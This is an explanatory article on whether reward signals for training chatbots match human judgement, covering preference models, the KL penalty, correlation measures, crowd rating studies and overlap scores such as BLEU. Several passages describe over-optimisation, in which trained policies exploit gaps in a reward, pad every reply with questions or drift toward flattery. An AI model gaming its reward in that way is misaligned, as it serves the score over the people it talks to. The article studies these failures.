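# Do reward models capture what makes a conversation good?

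## What does it mean for a reward to match people's idea of a good conversation?

A dialogue system is a program that converses in ordinary language, such as a companion app or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Most now run on a language model, a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word and builds a reply by drawing one word after another. Developers first train the network to predict text, but this doesn't necessarily make it good to talk to. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* that chatbots at the time answered "I don't know" to almost anything, because the phrase is common in recorded dialogue and fits nearly every context. Today's far larger models mostly avoid this problem, but developers still train them further, using a signal that marks one reply as better than another.

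A reward function supplies that signal. It is any rule that gives a reply, or a whole conversation, a number that training tries to raise. Ideally the number would be people's own judgement, but nobody can rate every reply over thousands of rounds of training. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for that judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the most common method, starts from the premise that no universally good reward function for chatbots exists. The practical question is how closely a given proxy matches people's judgement, and under what conditions.

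### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by scored trial. The dialogue model acts as a policy, a rule for choosing replies, and each round has four steps. The policy receives a context, which is the conversation so far. It generates a reply. The reward function scores the reply. An update then changes the network's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable in such contexts and low-scoring ones less so. In symbols, with $x$ for the context, $y$ for the reply and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$, the basic update is

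$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make this reply more likely. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the reply was, usually relative to the policy's average. If replies to some message average 0.5, a reply that scores 0.8 has a positive $\Psi$ and becomes more frequent, while one that scores 0.2 becomes rarer. People's preferences enter this equation only through the score, so any preference the reward function omits has no effect on the update.

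Li and colleagues trained a chatbot by letting two copies of it talk to each other for up to five turns and adding up the rewards, so that the reward for a reply could reflect what came after it. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues treated each word as a separate choice from a vocabulary of 20,000 and trained on about 45,000 recorded exchanges with people instead of on live conversation. The standard setup today, as Lambert describes it, is simpler. The model writes one complete reply to one prompt and receives one number as its reward. This is convenient, but the reward doesn't reflect where the conversation goes afterwards.

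### Where the number comes from

The simplest rewards are formulas over the text. Jaques and colleagues gave their bot half a point if its reply contained a question word and another half if it contained a question mark. They also penalised repeated words and rewarded replies that shared words with the user's message. Li and colleagues used a formula with three terms. The first lowered the reward if the reply was likely to draw one of eight stock dull answers, such as "I have no idea". The second penalised an agent for saying much the same thing in two consecutive turns, and the third rewarded coherence with the preceding turns. The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Computing these terms takes a language model, but the researchers decided what counted as good, and the score used no human ratings. Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended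 Conversational Agents* that it was unclear whether the formula correlated with human judgement.

Other rewards use a classifier built for a different task. For sentiment, Jaques and colleagues used DeepMoji, a network trained on a very large set of tweets to predict which emojis they contained. DeepMoji outputs a probability for each of 64 emojis. The researchers gave cheerful emojis positive weights and gloomy ones negative weights, and used the weighted sum of the probabilities as the reward. They also computed a toxicity score with a classifier trained on data from a public competition on abusive comments. Such a classifier can be very good at its original task and still be a poor guide to whether a conversation is good. For example, a cheerful reply to news of a bereavement would get a high sentiment score.

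A reward model in the usual sense is a network trained on people's judgements of the replies themselves. Sometimes the data are ratings, say from 1 to 5, which the network learns to predict. More often they are preference pairs, each with two replies to the same context and a label for the one a person preferred.

### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair contains no number, only a choice. To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring reply $i$ to reply $j$ depends only on the difference:

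$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a 2-point lead raises that to about 88%. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes none of these figures, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the network scores the preferred reply 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below.

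Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that reward models don't have to use the Bradley-Terry formula, because they only need to rank replies correctly for later training to work. Scoring each reply with a single number is a more serious limitation. If people prefer a funny reply to a careful one, the careful one to a brief one, and the brief one to the funny one, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Such cycles can appear when different people, or the same person in different moods, weigh qualities differently. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) addresses this problem.

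The formula works equally well for whole conversations, but the data are the obstacle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the widely used preference sets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. A model fitted to these sets has little chance to learn what makes a conversation coherent over ten turns.

Reward models also differ in what they output. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number per reply. A generative reward model writes its judgement in words. Usually, developers give it the context, two replies and some instructions, and it writes an explanation followed by a verdict for one of the replies. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes using the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A" as a numerical score.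 In *EnGRICH* (2026), the model writes a critique before choosing a reply, and a separate verifier checks the critique against a short list of points that matter for the task.

Such lists of criteria, or rubrics, can also produce the reward directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes it as a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the reply's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Suppose "acknowledges the user's worry" has weight 0.6 and "gives usable advice" has weight 0.4. A reply that scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second gets a reward of 0.8. Rubrics are attractive because anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a policy can exploit whatever the rubric omits, so a higher score need not mean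 a better reply. Rubrics also don't fit neatly into either hand-written formulas or learned judgement. And an off-the-shelf language model that developers only prompt to act as judge resembles the borrowed sentiment classifier more than its fluent explanations suggest, since nobody has fitted it to people's ratings of these conversations.

### The KL penalty

A policy free to chase its reward will go wherever the reward is highest, including out of normal English. In the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, a bot trained only to maximise a reward that favoured questions produced nothing but questions, each one padded to the maximum length. The usual protection is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's word probabilities away from those of the model it started from, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

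$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to replies that the reference model would rarely have produced. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

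*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact optimal policy for this objective as $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose one reply is 100 times rarer than another under the reference model but has a reward 1 point higher. At $\beta = 1$, its odds relative to the other reply rise by a factor of $e$, which leaves it about 37 times rarer. At $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, which makes it about 220 times more common. Changing $\beta$ alone can therefore determine whether the policy stays close to the reference model or mostly follows the reward function.

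The penalty keeps the policy close to language that people might plausibly write, but it contains no information about what they like. Flattery, for example, is ordinary English, so a policy can probably become much more flattering while incurring only a small penalty.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a proxy follows people, researchers collect replies, have people rate them, compute the proxy for the same replies and correlate the two lists. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

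$$\rho_P = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}},$$

where $h_i$ is the human rating of reply $i$, $s_i$ its proxy score, and the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks, so it registers only whether the two lists put the replies in the same order.

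An invented example shows what both can hide. A user writes that they have a job interview tomorrow and cannot sleep. People rate five replies from 1 to 7, and a sentiment classifier scores the same replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Human rating | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| "Interview the the sleep no." | 1 | 0.1 |
| "Trains are usually late." | 2 | 0.2 |
| "You're amazing and everyone will love you!" | 5 | 0.9 |
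| "That's a horrible feeling. I'm sure you'll do well." | 6 | 0.8 |
| "That sounds stressful. Is there one question you're dreading? We could go through it now." | 7 | 0.7 |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.89, which most researchers would call strong, and Spearman's is 0.60. Tests of reward models usually count correctly ordered pairs instead, and the proxy gets seven of the ten right. But it ranks the three decent replies in exactly the reverse order, and both coefficients for those three are −1. The overall figures look respectable because the proxy separates real answers from gibberish and irrelevant replies, which is easy. Training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring replies, and this proxy gives its highest score to the decent reply that people liked least.

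A correlation also depends on what the reward is compared with. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained a network to score dialogues in which they had labelled each genuine human reply +1 and each reply taken at random from another dialogue −1. Given at least ten sentences of history, its predictions correlated strongly with those labels. They judged this result better than the 0.40 that an earlier team had reported for a learned reward, but the earlier figure was a correlation with crowd workers' ratings of quality. Distinguishing real replies from random ones is a different and probably easier task, so the comparison does not show that the newer score was closer to people's judgments of quality.

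How well a reward matches human judgment also depends on whether researchers compare single replies (turn level), whole conversations (dialogue level) or the averages of several systems (system level). A score that ranks systems correctly may not help much in choosing between two replies. Human raters also disagree, which limits how closely any score can be expected to match their judgments.

### Existing replies and trained replies

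All these calculations measure whether the score agrees with people on existing replies, written by people or by earlier systems. Strong agreement on those replies does not guarantee that the score will still agree with people on the replies a policy produces after training on it.

Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate rewards on replies that users had voted up or down, and kept those that were higher for the upvoted replies. One of these was positive sentiment in the bot's own words. They then trained a bot on that reward alone, and people who chatted with it rated its quality 1.90 out of 7, the lowest of eight bots that were each trained on a single reward. The same model had scored 2.65 before reinforcement learning. Each figure rests on 40 ratings, and the margins of error overlap slightly. All eight bots scored below the starting model, so the training method probably accounts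 for part of the drop. The models were also tiny by present standards. Lambert nonetheless describes the same pattern, called over-optimisation, in the training of current language models, where the reward can keep rising after people have begun to judge the replies as worse.

The toy example illustrates how this can happen. A policy trained on that sentiment score would at first produce more replies like the third, which people might well consider an improvement on its earlier remarks about trains. Further training would favour replies more effusive than any of the five. Nobody rated such replies when the correlation of 0.89 was computed, so it is no evidence about them. The correlation remains a fair guide if a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the material on which people and proxy were compared. If $\beta$ is small, somebody has to collect new ratings of what the trained policy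 writes.

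## Which qualities make people rate a conversation highly?

People interviewed for *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) said they valued common ground, trust, active listening and humour, though how much each mattered depended on the purpose of the conversation and on the partner. Researchers who test dialogue systems tend to ask raters about fluency, relevance and interest, and less often about trust or humour.

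### The questions raters answer

Two studies can use the same label for different questions. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018) had people rate replies to someone describing an emotional experience, and its fluency question was whether they could understand the replies. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues asked how naturally the chatbot spoke English. "Me also very sad for you" is easy to understand but isn't natural English, so it would get a high fluency rating on the first question and a low one on the second. Researchers also use different labels for much the same quality, which Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note is called fluency, readability or grammaticality in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*.

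In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) replaced questions with statements, and raters marked how far they agreed with each one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Quality | Question from See and colleagues | Statement from Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | "The conversation with the chatbot was fun/enjoyable." |
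| Humanness | "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" | "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot…" |
| Repetition | "How repetitive was this user?" | "I felt that the chatbot kept being repetitive…" |
| Relatedness | "How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said?" | "The chatbot stays on topic." |

A chatbot that responds to every message but keeps changing the subject could score well on attention and badly on staying on topic. Neither questionnaire covers diversity except through repetition, and neither covers empathy. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* assessed whether responses showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. In *RADE*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) had annotators consider empathic support as well, so a reply that recognises someone's grief and then changes the subject would probably lose marks only in their study.

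Studies even define "overall quality" differently. Shi and colleagues calculated it from the separate ratings, weighted by users' preferences. Ji and colleagues averaged all seven of their statements, so a chatbot scores lower if it is obviously a chatbot. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports the same problem with coherence. Some automatic scores followed coherence ratings closely in one dataset and poorly in another, but it was unclear whether the raters had meant the same thing by coherence, because the creators of one dataset had not published their exact instructions.

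*ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) tested different wordings of its questions and kept the ones that worked best. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused one of them, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", because its wording had been chosen to maximise agreement between raters. Agreement makes results easier to establish, but a question that raters answer alike isn't necessarily the one a developer needs answered.

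### Changing one attribute at a time

See and colleagues varied attributes of a chatbot and measured how people's ratings changed. Crowdworkers played a getting-acquainted game in which each partner received a short invented biography. They talked for six turns with one of 28 versions of the chatbot, or with another person, and then answered eight questions, mostly on a four-point scale. More than 100 people rated each version, for a total of over 2,800 conversations with chatbots.

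The researchers controlled four attributes:

- Repetition: how often the chatbot reused words and word pairs from its earlier messages.
- Specificity: how rare its words were. The rarity of a word $w$ is $\log(R/c_w)$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where $R$ is the number of replies in the dataset and $c_w$ the number that contain the word.
- Relatedness: how close its words were in meaning to the partner's last message, according to numerical representations of word meaning.
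- Question-asking: the share of its replies that contained a question mark.

Some versions of the chatbot added a bonus or penalty to each candidate word's log-probability as they wrote. Others were trained to follow a setting such as "70% questions". None used reinforcement learning. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 4, plus or minus about 0.1, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters.

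| Conversation partner | Engagingness | Humanness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.09 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 2.96 | 2.44 | 3.45 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 | 3.54 |
| Another person | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Reducing repetition made by far the largest difference. The best chatbot came within 0.05 of a human partner on engagingness, while no version scored above 2.62 on humanness. People can evidently enjoy a conversation with something they take for a machine, so a reward for sounding human would have been a poor proxy for enjoyment here. The near-tie on engagingness is less impressive because an average of 3 means that people "somewhat" enjoyed the chat, and the game itself may have kept human partners from scoring higher.

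The other attributes had a best level, beyond which ratings fell. Engagingness was 2.41 at the most generic setting, 2.96 when the chatbot's words were about as rare as people's, and 2.39 at the most specific setting, which often produced gibberish. The chatbot did best when it asked a question in about 66% of its replies. Engagingness was 2.84 with almost no questions and 2.74 with a question in nearly every reply, though these differences are small relative to the margins of error. A reward that increases with each question, like the one Jaques and colleagues used, keeps rising past the best rate.

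The researchers read 100 examples and chose a relatedness setting that seemed less likely to ignore the user. But crowdworkers rated it slightly worse for listening (3.13 against 3.21) and clearly worse for making sense (3.41 against 3.70). See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers mind slight nonsense more than researchers do and mind generic remarks less. A reward function based on its designer's own taste could therefore favor conversations that other people rate lower.

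### Making crowd ratings repeatable

Crowd ratings had a poor reputation by then. The organisers of one chatbot competition had thrown out their live ratings because so many conversations were senseless or ignored the instructions. To address this, Ji and colleagues used a check that doesn't require raters to agree with one another. Each worker held six conversations of at least ten messages, five with genuine chatbots and one with a deliberately broken chatbot, in random order. The broken chatbot picked replies at random from other dialogues and replaced some of their words with words from elsewhere. The researchers discarded a worker's data unless the worker rated the broken chatbot significantly lower than the others.

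They then corrected for personal rating habits by converting each rating $x$ from worker $w$ into

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}_w}{s_w},$$

where $\bar{x}_w$ is the average of all that worker's ratings and $s_w$ their standard deviation. A 90 from someone who averages 80 with a deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does a 60 from someone who averages 40 with a deviation of 20.

In the first round, 173 of 249 workers passed the check, leaving 1,075 conversations. In the second, 139 of 248 passed, leaving 838. The ten chatbots' overall scores in the two rounds correlated at $r = 0.969$, and each round cost no more than $250. The statement about being obviously a chatbot had the lowest correlation between rounds, 0.646, perhaps because every system got a low score on it, so the scores varied little.

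This is strong evidence that the method ranks systems reliably when ratings are averaged over roughly 80 to 110 conversations per system. For pairs of workers who passed the check and rated the same set of chatbots, correlations were most often between 0.6 and 0.7. The ten systems also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A repeatable rating can still measure the wrong thing, since any bias that most raters share will appear in both rounds.

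### One quality or several?

One such bias is the halo effect, in which a person's general impression colours their ratings of particular qualities. Someone who enjoyed a chat may rate it as fluent and attentive without having thought much about either. In Ji and colleagues' first round, the systems' scores for being interesting correlated at 0.992 with their scores for being fun and at 0.949 with their scores for being fluent. The halo effect could explain this, but it could also be that better chatbots really are better at most things. We can't tell which from correlations across only ten systems.

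Raters did distinguish between some qualities. Ratings for staying on topic and avoiding repetition had a correlation of only 0.122. One chatbot, built on a memory network, scored best for avoiding repetition and about average for staying on topic, while the chatbot with the highest overall score was best at staying on topic and about average at avoiding repetition. In See and colleagues' study, reducing repetition raised the fluency rating from 3.09 to 3.53, which looks like a halo effect, although people might reasonably find repetition unnatural in English. But the study's stronger setting for rare words lowered fluency to 3.34 without lowering interestingness, so raters weren't simply repeating one overall judgment across all eight ratings.

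Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran a larger test in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. In their pilot, 514 Americans used six language models for everyday tasks such as planning meals and rated them on 30 scales. Factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings, reduced these to four: task performance and reasoning; fluidity and adaptiveness; communication style; and trust, ethics and safety. When the researchers tried to treat task effectiveness and reasoning as separate factors, the estimated correlation between them was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the data gave no basis for separating them. Empathy had no factor of its own, and the pilot had asked about it together with honesty and fairness. Petrova and colleagues accept that it may matter separately in some settings.

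This affects how to read any claim that a score measures one particular quality. Suppose that empathy and fluency ratings correlate at 0.9, and that a proposed empathy score correlates at 0.6 with each. The partial correlation, which removes what fluency ratings already account for, is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.9^2)}} \approx 0.17.$$

Most of the apparent success would come from whatever the two ratings share. A policy trained on that score might become more fluent or generally more pleasant without responding any better to people's feelings.

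Raters for *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2022) agreed so little on fluency that the researchers dropped it from their main experiment. They suggested that all the systems were already fluent, so raters had only tiny differences to judge. A low correlation between fluency and overall quality may therefore mean only that everything in the sample was fluent, and people would still notice if training reintroduced broken English.

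### Participants, readers and single replies

Someone reading a transcript can look back over earlier turns but doesn't know what the user wanted from the conversation. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compared expert and user ratings of chats from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. An expert rated each chat on seven qualities, and both the expert and the user rated its overall quality. Relevance and proactivity tracked overall quality most clearly, and the link was stronger when the expert gave the overall rating. The paper attributes this difference to the expert's chance to review previous turns. But the expert also rated the seven qualities, so a halo effect could explain at least part of the difference. Grammaticality had a slight negative correlation with overall quality.

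Users and outside judges can still agree on which systems are better. Ji and colleagues cite a report from the same competition in which scores from general users and from Amazon employees correlated at 0.93, although the employees' ratings were 20% lower on average. The report did not give the number of judgements used to calculate the correlation.

The format of the question can matter as much as who answers it. In See and colleagues' main experiment, using rarer words barely raised the chatbot's interestingness rating, from 2.84 to 2.94. When other crowdworkers read two transcripts side by side, 75.5% found the chatbot with rarer words more interesting. Direct comparison is probably more sensitive, but the question also changed. Participants rated how interesting the conversation was, including the game, while readers judged which speaker was more interesting.

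Comparisons also become unreliable when the difference is small. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), readers compared pairs of conversations that a language model had already scored for empathy. They picked the higher-scored one 79% of the time when the scores differed by 10 points, 65% at 5 points and 51%, about chance, at 1 point. Yet the ranking of 150 conversations derived from all their choices correlated at 0.85 with the model's ranking. As in the job-interview example, scores can correlate strongly with people's judgments overall but poorly predict which of two similar conversations they will pick. This matters for training because a policy late in training may produce mostly similar conversations.

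Judging single replies takes less work than judging whole conversations, but as *ACUTE-EVAL* points out, nobody can tell from one reply whether a chatbot repeats itself. Repetition was the fault that mattered most to See and colleagues' raters. Results also vary from turn to turn. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a human-written and a model-written reply at each of 23 turns. Most preferred the human reply at 20 of them, but the share who chose the model's reply ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, so a study of turn 19 alone would have found that most people preferred the model's reply.

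### What users of recent assistants prefer

In their main study, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie overall and on each of the four dimensions from the pilot. Identical messages keep the comparison fair, but a follow-up question that suits one model's answer may not suit the other's. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, so the results apply more to assistants than to companions.

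Only 10% of the overall judgements were ties, against 65% for trust, ethics and safety. People could therefore prefer one model overall and still rate the two equal on trust, which is hard to explain by a halo effect alone. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom reveal whether a model deserves trust, or that the models have become similarly trustworthy. In either case, a reward model trained on such overall choices would probably learn little about trustworthiness, which some of the people interviewed in 2019 considered necessary for a long conversation.

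The models' rankings also varied by dimension. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came second on fluidity and twelfth on trust.

Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth among people over 55. Developers who collect ratings mainly from young volunteers could fit those ratings closely and still train a model that older users like less.

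## Does overlap with a human reply predict how good people find a reply?

Dialogue researchers borrowed a widely used proxy for reply quality from machine translation. They take a recorded conversation, have the chatbot write the next reply, and count how many words it shares with the reference reply, which is what a person wrote at that point. This needs no raters, so it would be a convenient reward if people also preferred replies with more overlap.

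### How BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE work

BLEU, the best-known overlap score, dates from 2002. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words. For each length $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so "do do do do" gets one match in four if the reference has a single "do". BLEU then combines the precisions up to length $N$:

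$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N},$$

where $c$ is the number of words in the reply and $r$ the number in the reference. The first factor is the brevity penalty, without which a single matching word would get full marks.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The table shows scores for a sensible chatbot reply from the paper, followed by two invented replies.

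| Reply | Words matched | Word pairs matched | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| "Nah, let's do something fun." | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| "Nah, I hate that active stuff, let's do something." | 9 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.87 |

For "let's do something fun", the precisions are 0.8 and 0.5, and the square root of their product is 0.63. Multiplying by the penalty, $e^{1-9/5} = 0.45$, lowers the score to 0.28. This reply would get 0 on BLEU-4, the usual version, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference and a single zero precision makes the whole product zero. Programmers often avoid this with smoothing, which adds a small constant. The reply about the Turing film gets 0 on every version. The last reply gets 0.87, even though it rejects active pastimes, which is nearly the opposite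 of what the reference says.

METEOR also counts synonyms, different forms of the same word and paraphrases as matches. It combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's words that the reply covers. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. For "Nah, let's do something fun", that series is the four words "nah let's do something", which gives a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/9 and a combined score of 0.57. Neither method raises the Turing reply's score, because that reply differs from the reference in content as well as wording.

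### What people thought of the same replies

Liu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings on two datasets, one of casual conversations on Twitter and one of technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. For each dataset they took 20 contexts with five replies each. One reply was a random message from elsewhere, three came from dialogue systems, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the ratings.

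| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half of the human judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that the judges largely agreed on which replies were good, so noisy ratings can't explain the low figures above it. With only 100 replies per dataset, the true correlation for BLEU-2 on Twitter could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. On Ubuntu, no score's correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

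Some of the correlation with human ratings on Twitter had little to do with meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. All but four replies had BLEU-4 scores of one billionth or less. BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 came from the smoothing constant, which let matching single words and word pairs slightly affect the score.

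The overlap scores also fell when a reply's length differed more from the reference's, while human ratings barely changed. On Twitter, BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 when the lengths differed by about six words or fewer, and 0.10 when they differed by more. METEOR fell from 0.24 to 0.21. The human ratings were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that chance could easily explain. A policy trained on such a score would therefore be rewarded for matching the typical length of the references, even if people didn't care about it.

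In 2022, Ji and colleagues compared overlap with their crowdworkers' ratings of ten chatbots and found that chatbots with more overlap tended to be rated lower. The correlations across systems were −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L, −0.71 for BLEU-1 and −0.32 for METEOR. The comparison is indirect, since the overlap scores came from a standard test set and the ratings from live chats. The ten chatbots were also only five designs, each with and without an invented personality. Two of the designs, which wrote their replies word by word, took the bottom four places in the ratings, so the correlations may mostly reflect a gap between these and the other three. Developers did use overlap to compare chatbots, though. Ji and colleagues note that two competitions ranked entries by automatic scores first and let people judge only the leaders, which could have eliminated the chatbot people would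 have liked best.

### Many good replies, one reference

A better way of matching words wouldn't fix this, because most messages have many good replies and the reference is only one of them. A translator has to convey the meaning of the original sentence, so two good translations usually share a lot of words. But someone invited to the movies can accept, refuse, suggest another day or ask what's on. The reference is the reply one person chose, and nothing in the conversation determined that choice.

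Suppose there are ten equally common good ways to answer a message, and a reply scores high only if it answers in the same way as a reference reply. With one reference, a good reply has a 10% chance of scoring high. With five references written independently, the chance rises to $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, and reaching 90% takes 22 references. Real conversations probably allow more than ten good ways to reply.

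Overlap can also favour dull replies. A policy has to produce its reply without access to the reference, so the safest way to raise its expected score is to use words likely to appear in many possible references. This pushes it towards the stock phrases that early chatbots overused. It might also explain the negative correlations in Ji and colleagues' study, though they did not test this.

Early evidence gave only modest support to the expectation that using several references would help. Liu and colleagues cite work on Twitter conversations in which plain BLEU did not correlate strongly with human judgements, even with several references. DeltaBLEU, a modified version that also used people's ratings of each reference, reached a weak to moderate correlation. Someone has to write and rate those references, which removes much of the appeal of an automatic score.

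Overlap may do better where the task leaves little choice about what to say. If a restaurant system has already decided to say that a place is cheap and serves Thai food, the acceptable sentences will be fairly alike. Liu and colleagues thought BLEU would probably correlate better with human judgement there, but they had no data on it. Their Ubuntu results suggest that not every practical conversation is this constrained. Helpers can ask for an error message, suggest a command or link to a guide, and the right answer often depends on technical terms that the chatbots of the time rarely produced.

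The paper recommended looking for new scores, including models fitted to human ratings, an approach that ADEM and other trained metrics later took.

### Training a chatbot on overlap

A score that correlates weakly with people's judgement might still be useful as a reward. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, tested this on several language tasks with RL4LMs, their software library for training language models on any reward. For dialogue, they used DailyDialog, a collection of written everyday conversations with each message labelled by intent, such as informing, asking or directing. They gave a small GPT-2 model up to five previous messages and had it write the next one.

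The reward was a weighted sum of METEOR and an intent match, which the chatbot earned if a classifier assigned its reply the same intent as the reference. When reinforcement learning started from the untuned model, METEOR had a weight of 0.25 and the intent match 0.75. The intent match makes a little more room for different good replies, because two questions can match without sharing any words. But a good reply with a different intent from the reference still earns no intent reward. In one sample, a shop assistant recommends a "very reliable" radio and the reference reply is "How much is it?" One trained model answered "Cool! So what's the trouble with it?" This is also a question, so it would probably earn the intent reward, although it makes little sense after that recommendation.

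Crowdworkers rated 100 replies from each version of the chatbot on two five-point scales, with three people per reply. PPO and NLPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and supervised training means imitating the reference replies directly.

| Training | "Coherence" | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| PPO | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| NLPO | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Supervised | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 3.99 | 3.48 |
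| Supervised, then NLPO | 4.13 | 3.58 |

Reinforcement learning alone scored higher than supervised training on coherence and lower on quality, and both differences were statistically significant. Quality meant how appropriate the reply was in its context. Coherence appears to refer to the rating form's questions about fluency and grammaticality. If so, training on the reward produced replies that were better written than the supervised model's but suited the conversation less well. The paper's summary table lists reinforcement learning as better than supervised training for dialogue in human ratings, which is true only of the coherence ratings.

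Reinforcement learning generally raised the automatic scores, but the gain in quality over the untrained model was too small to be statistically reliable. Adding NLPO after supervised training did not change quality. Raters agreed poorly, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) between 0.11 and 0.25, so small differences in the table mean little.

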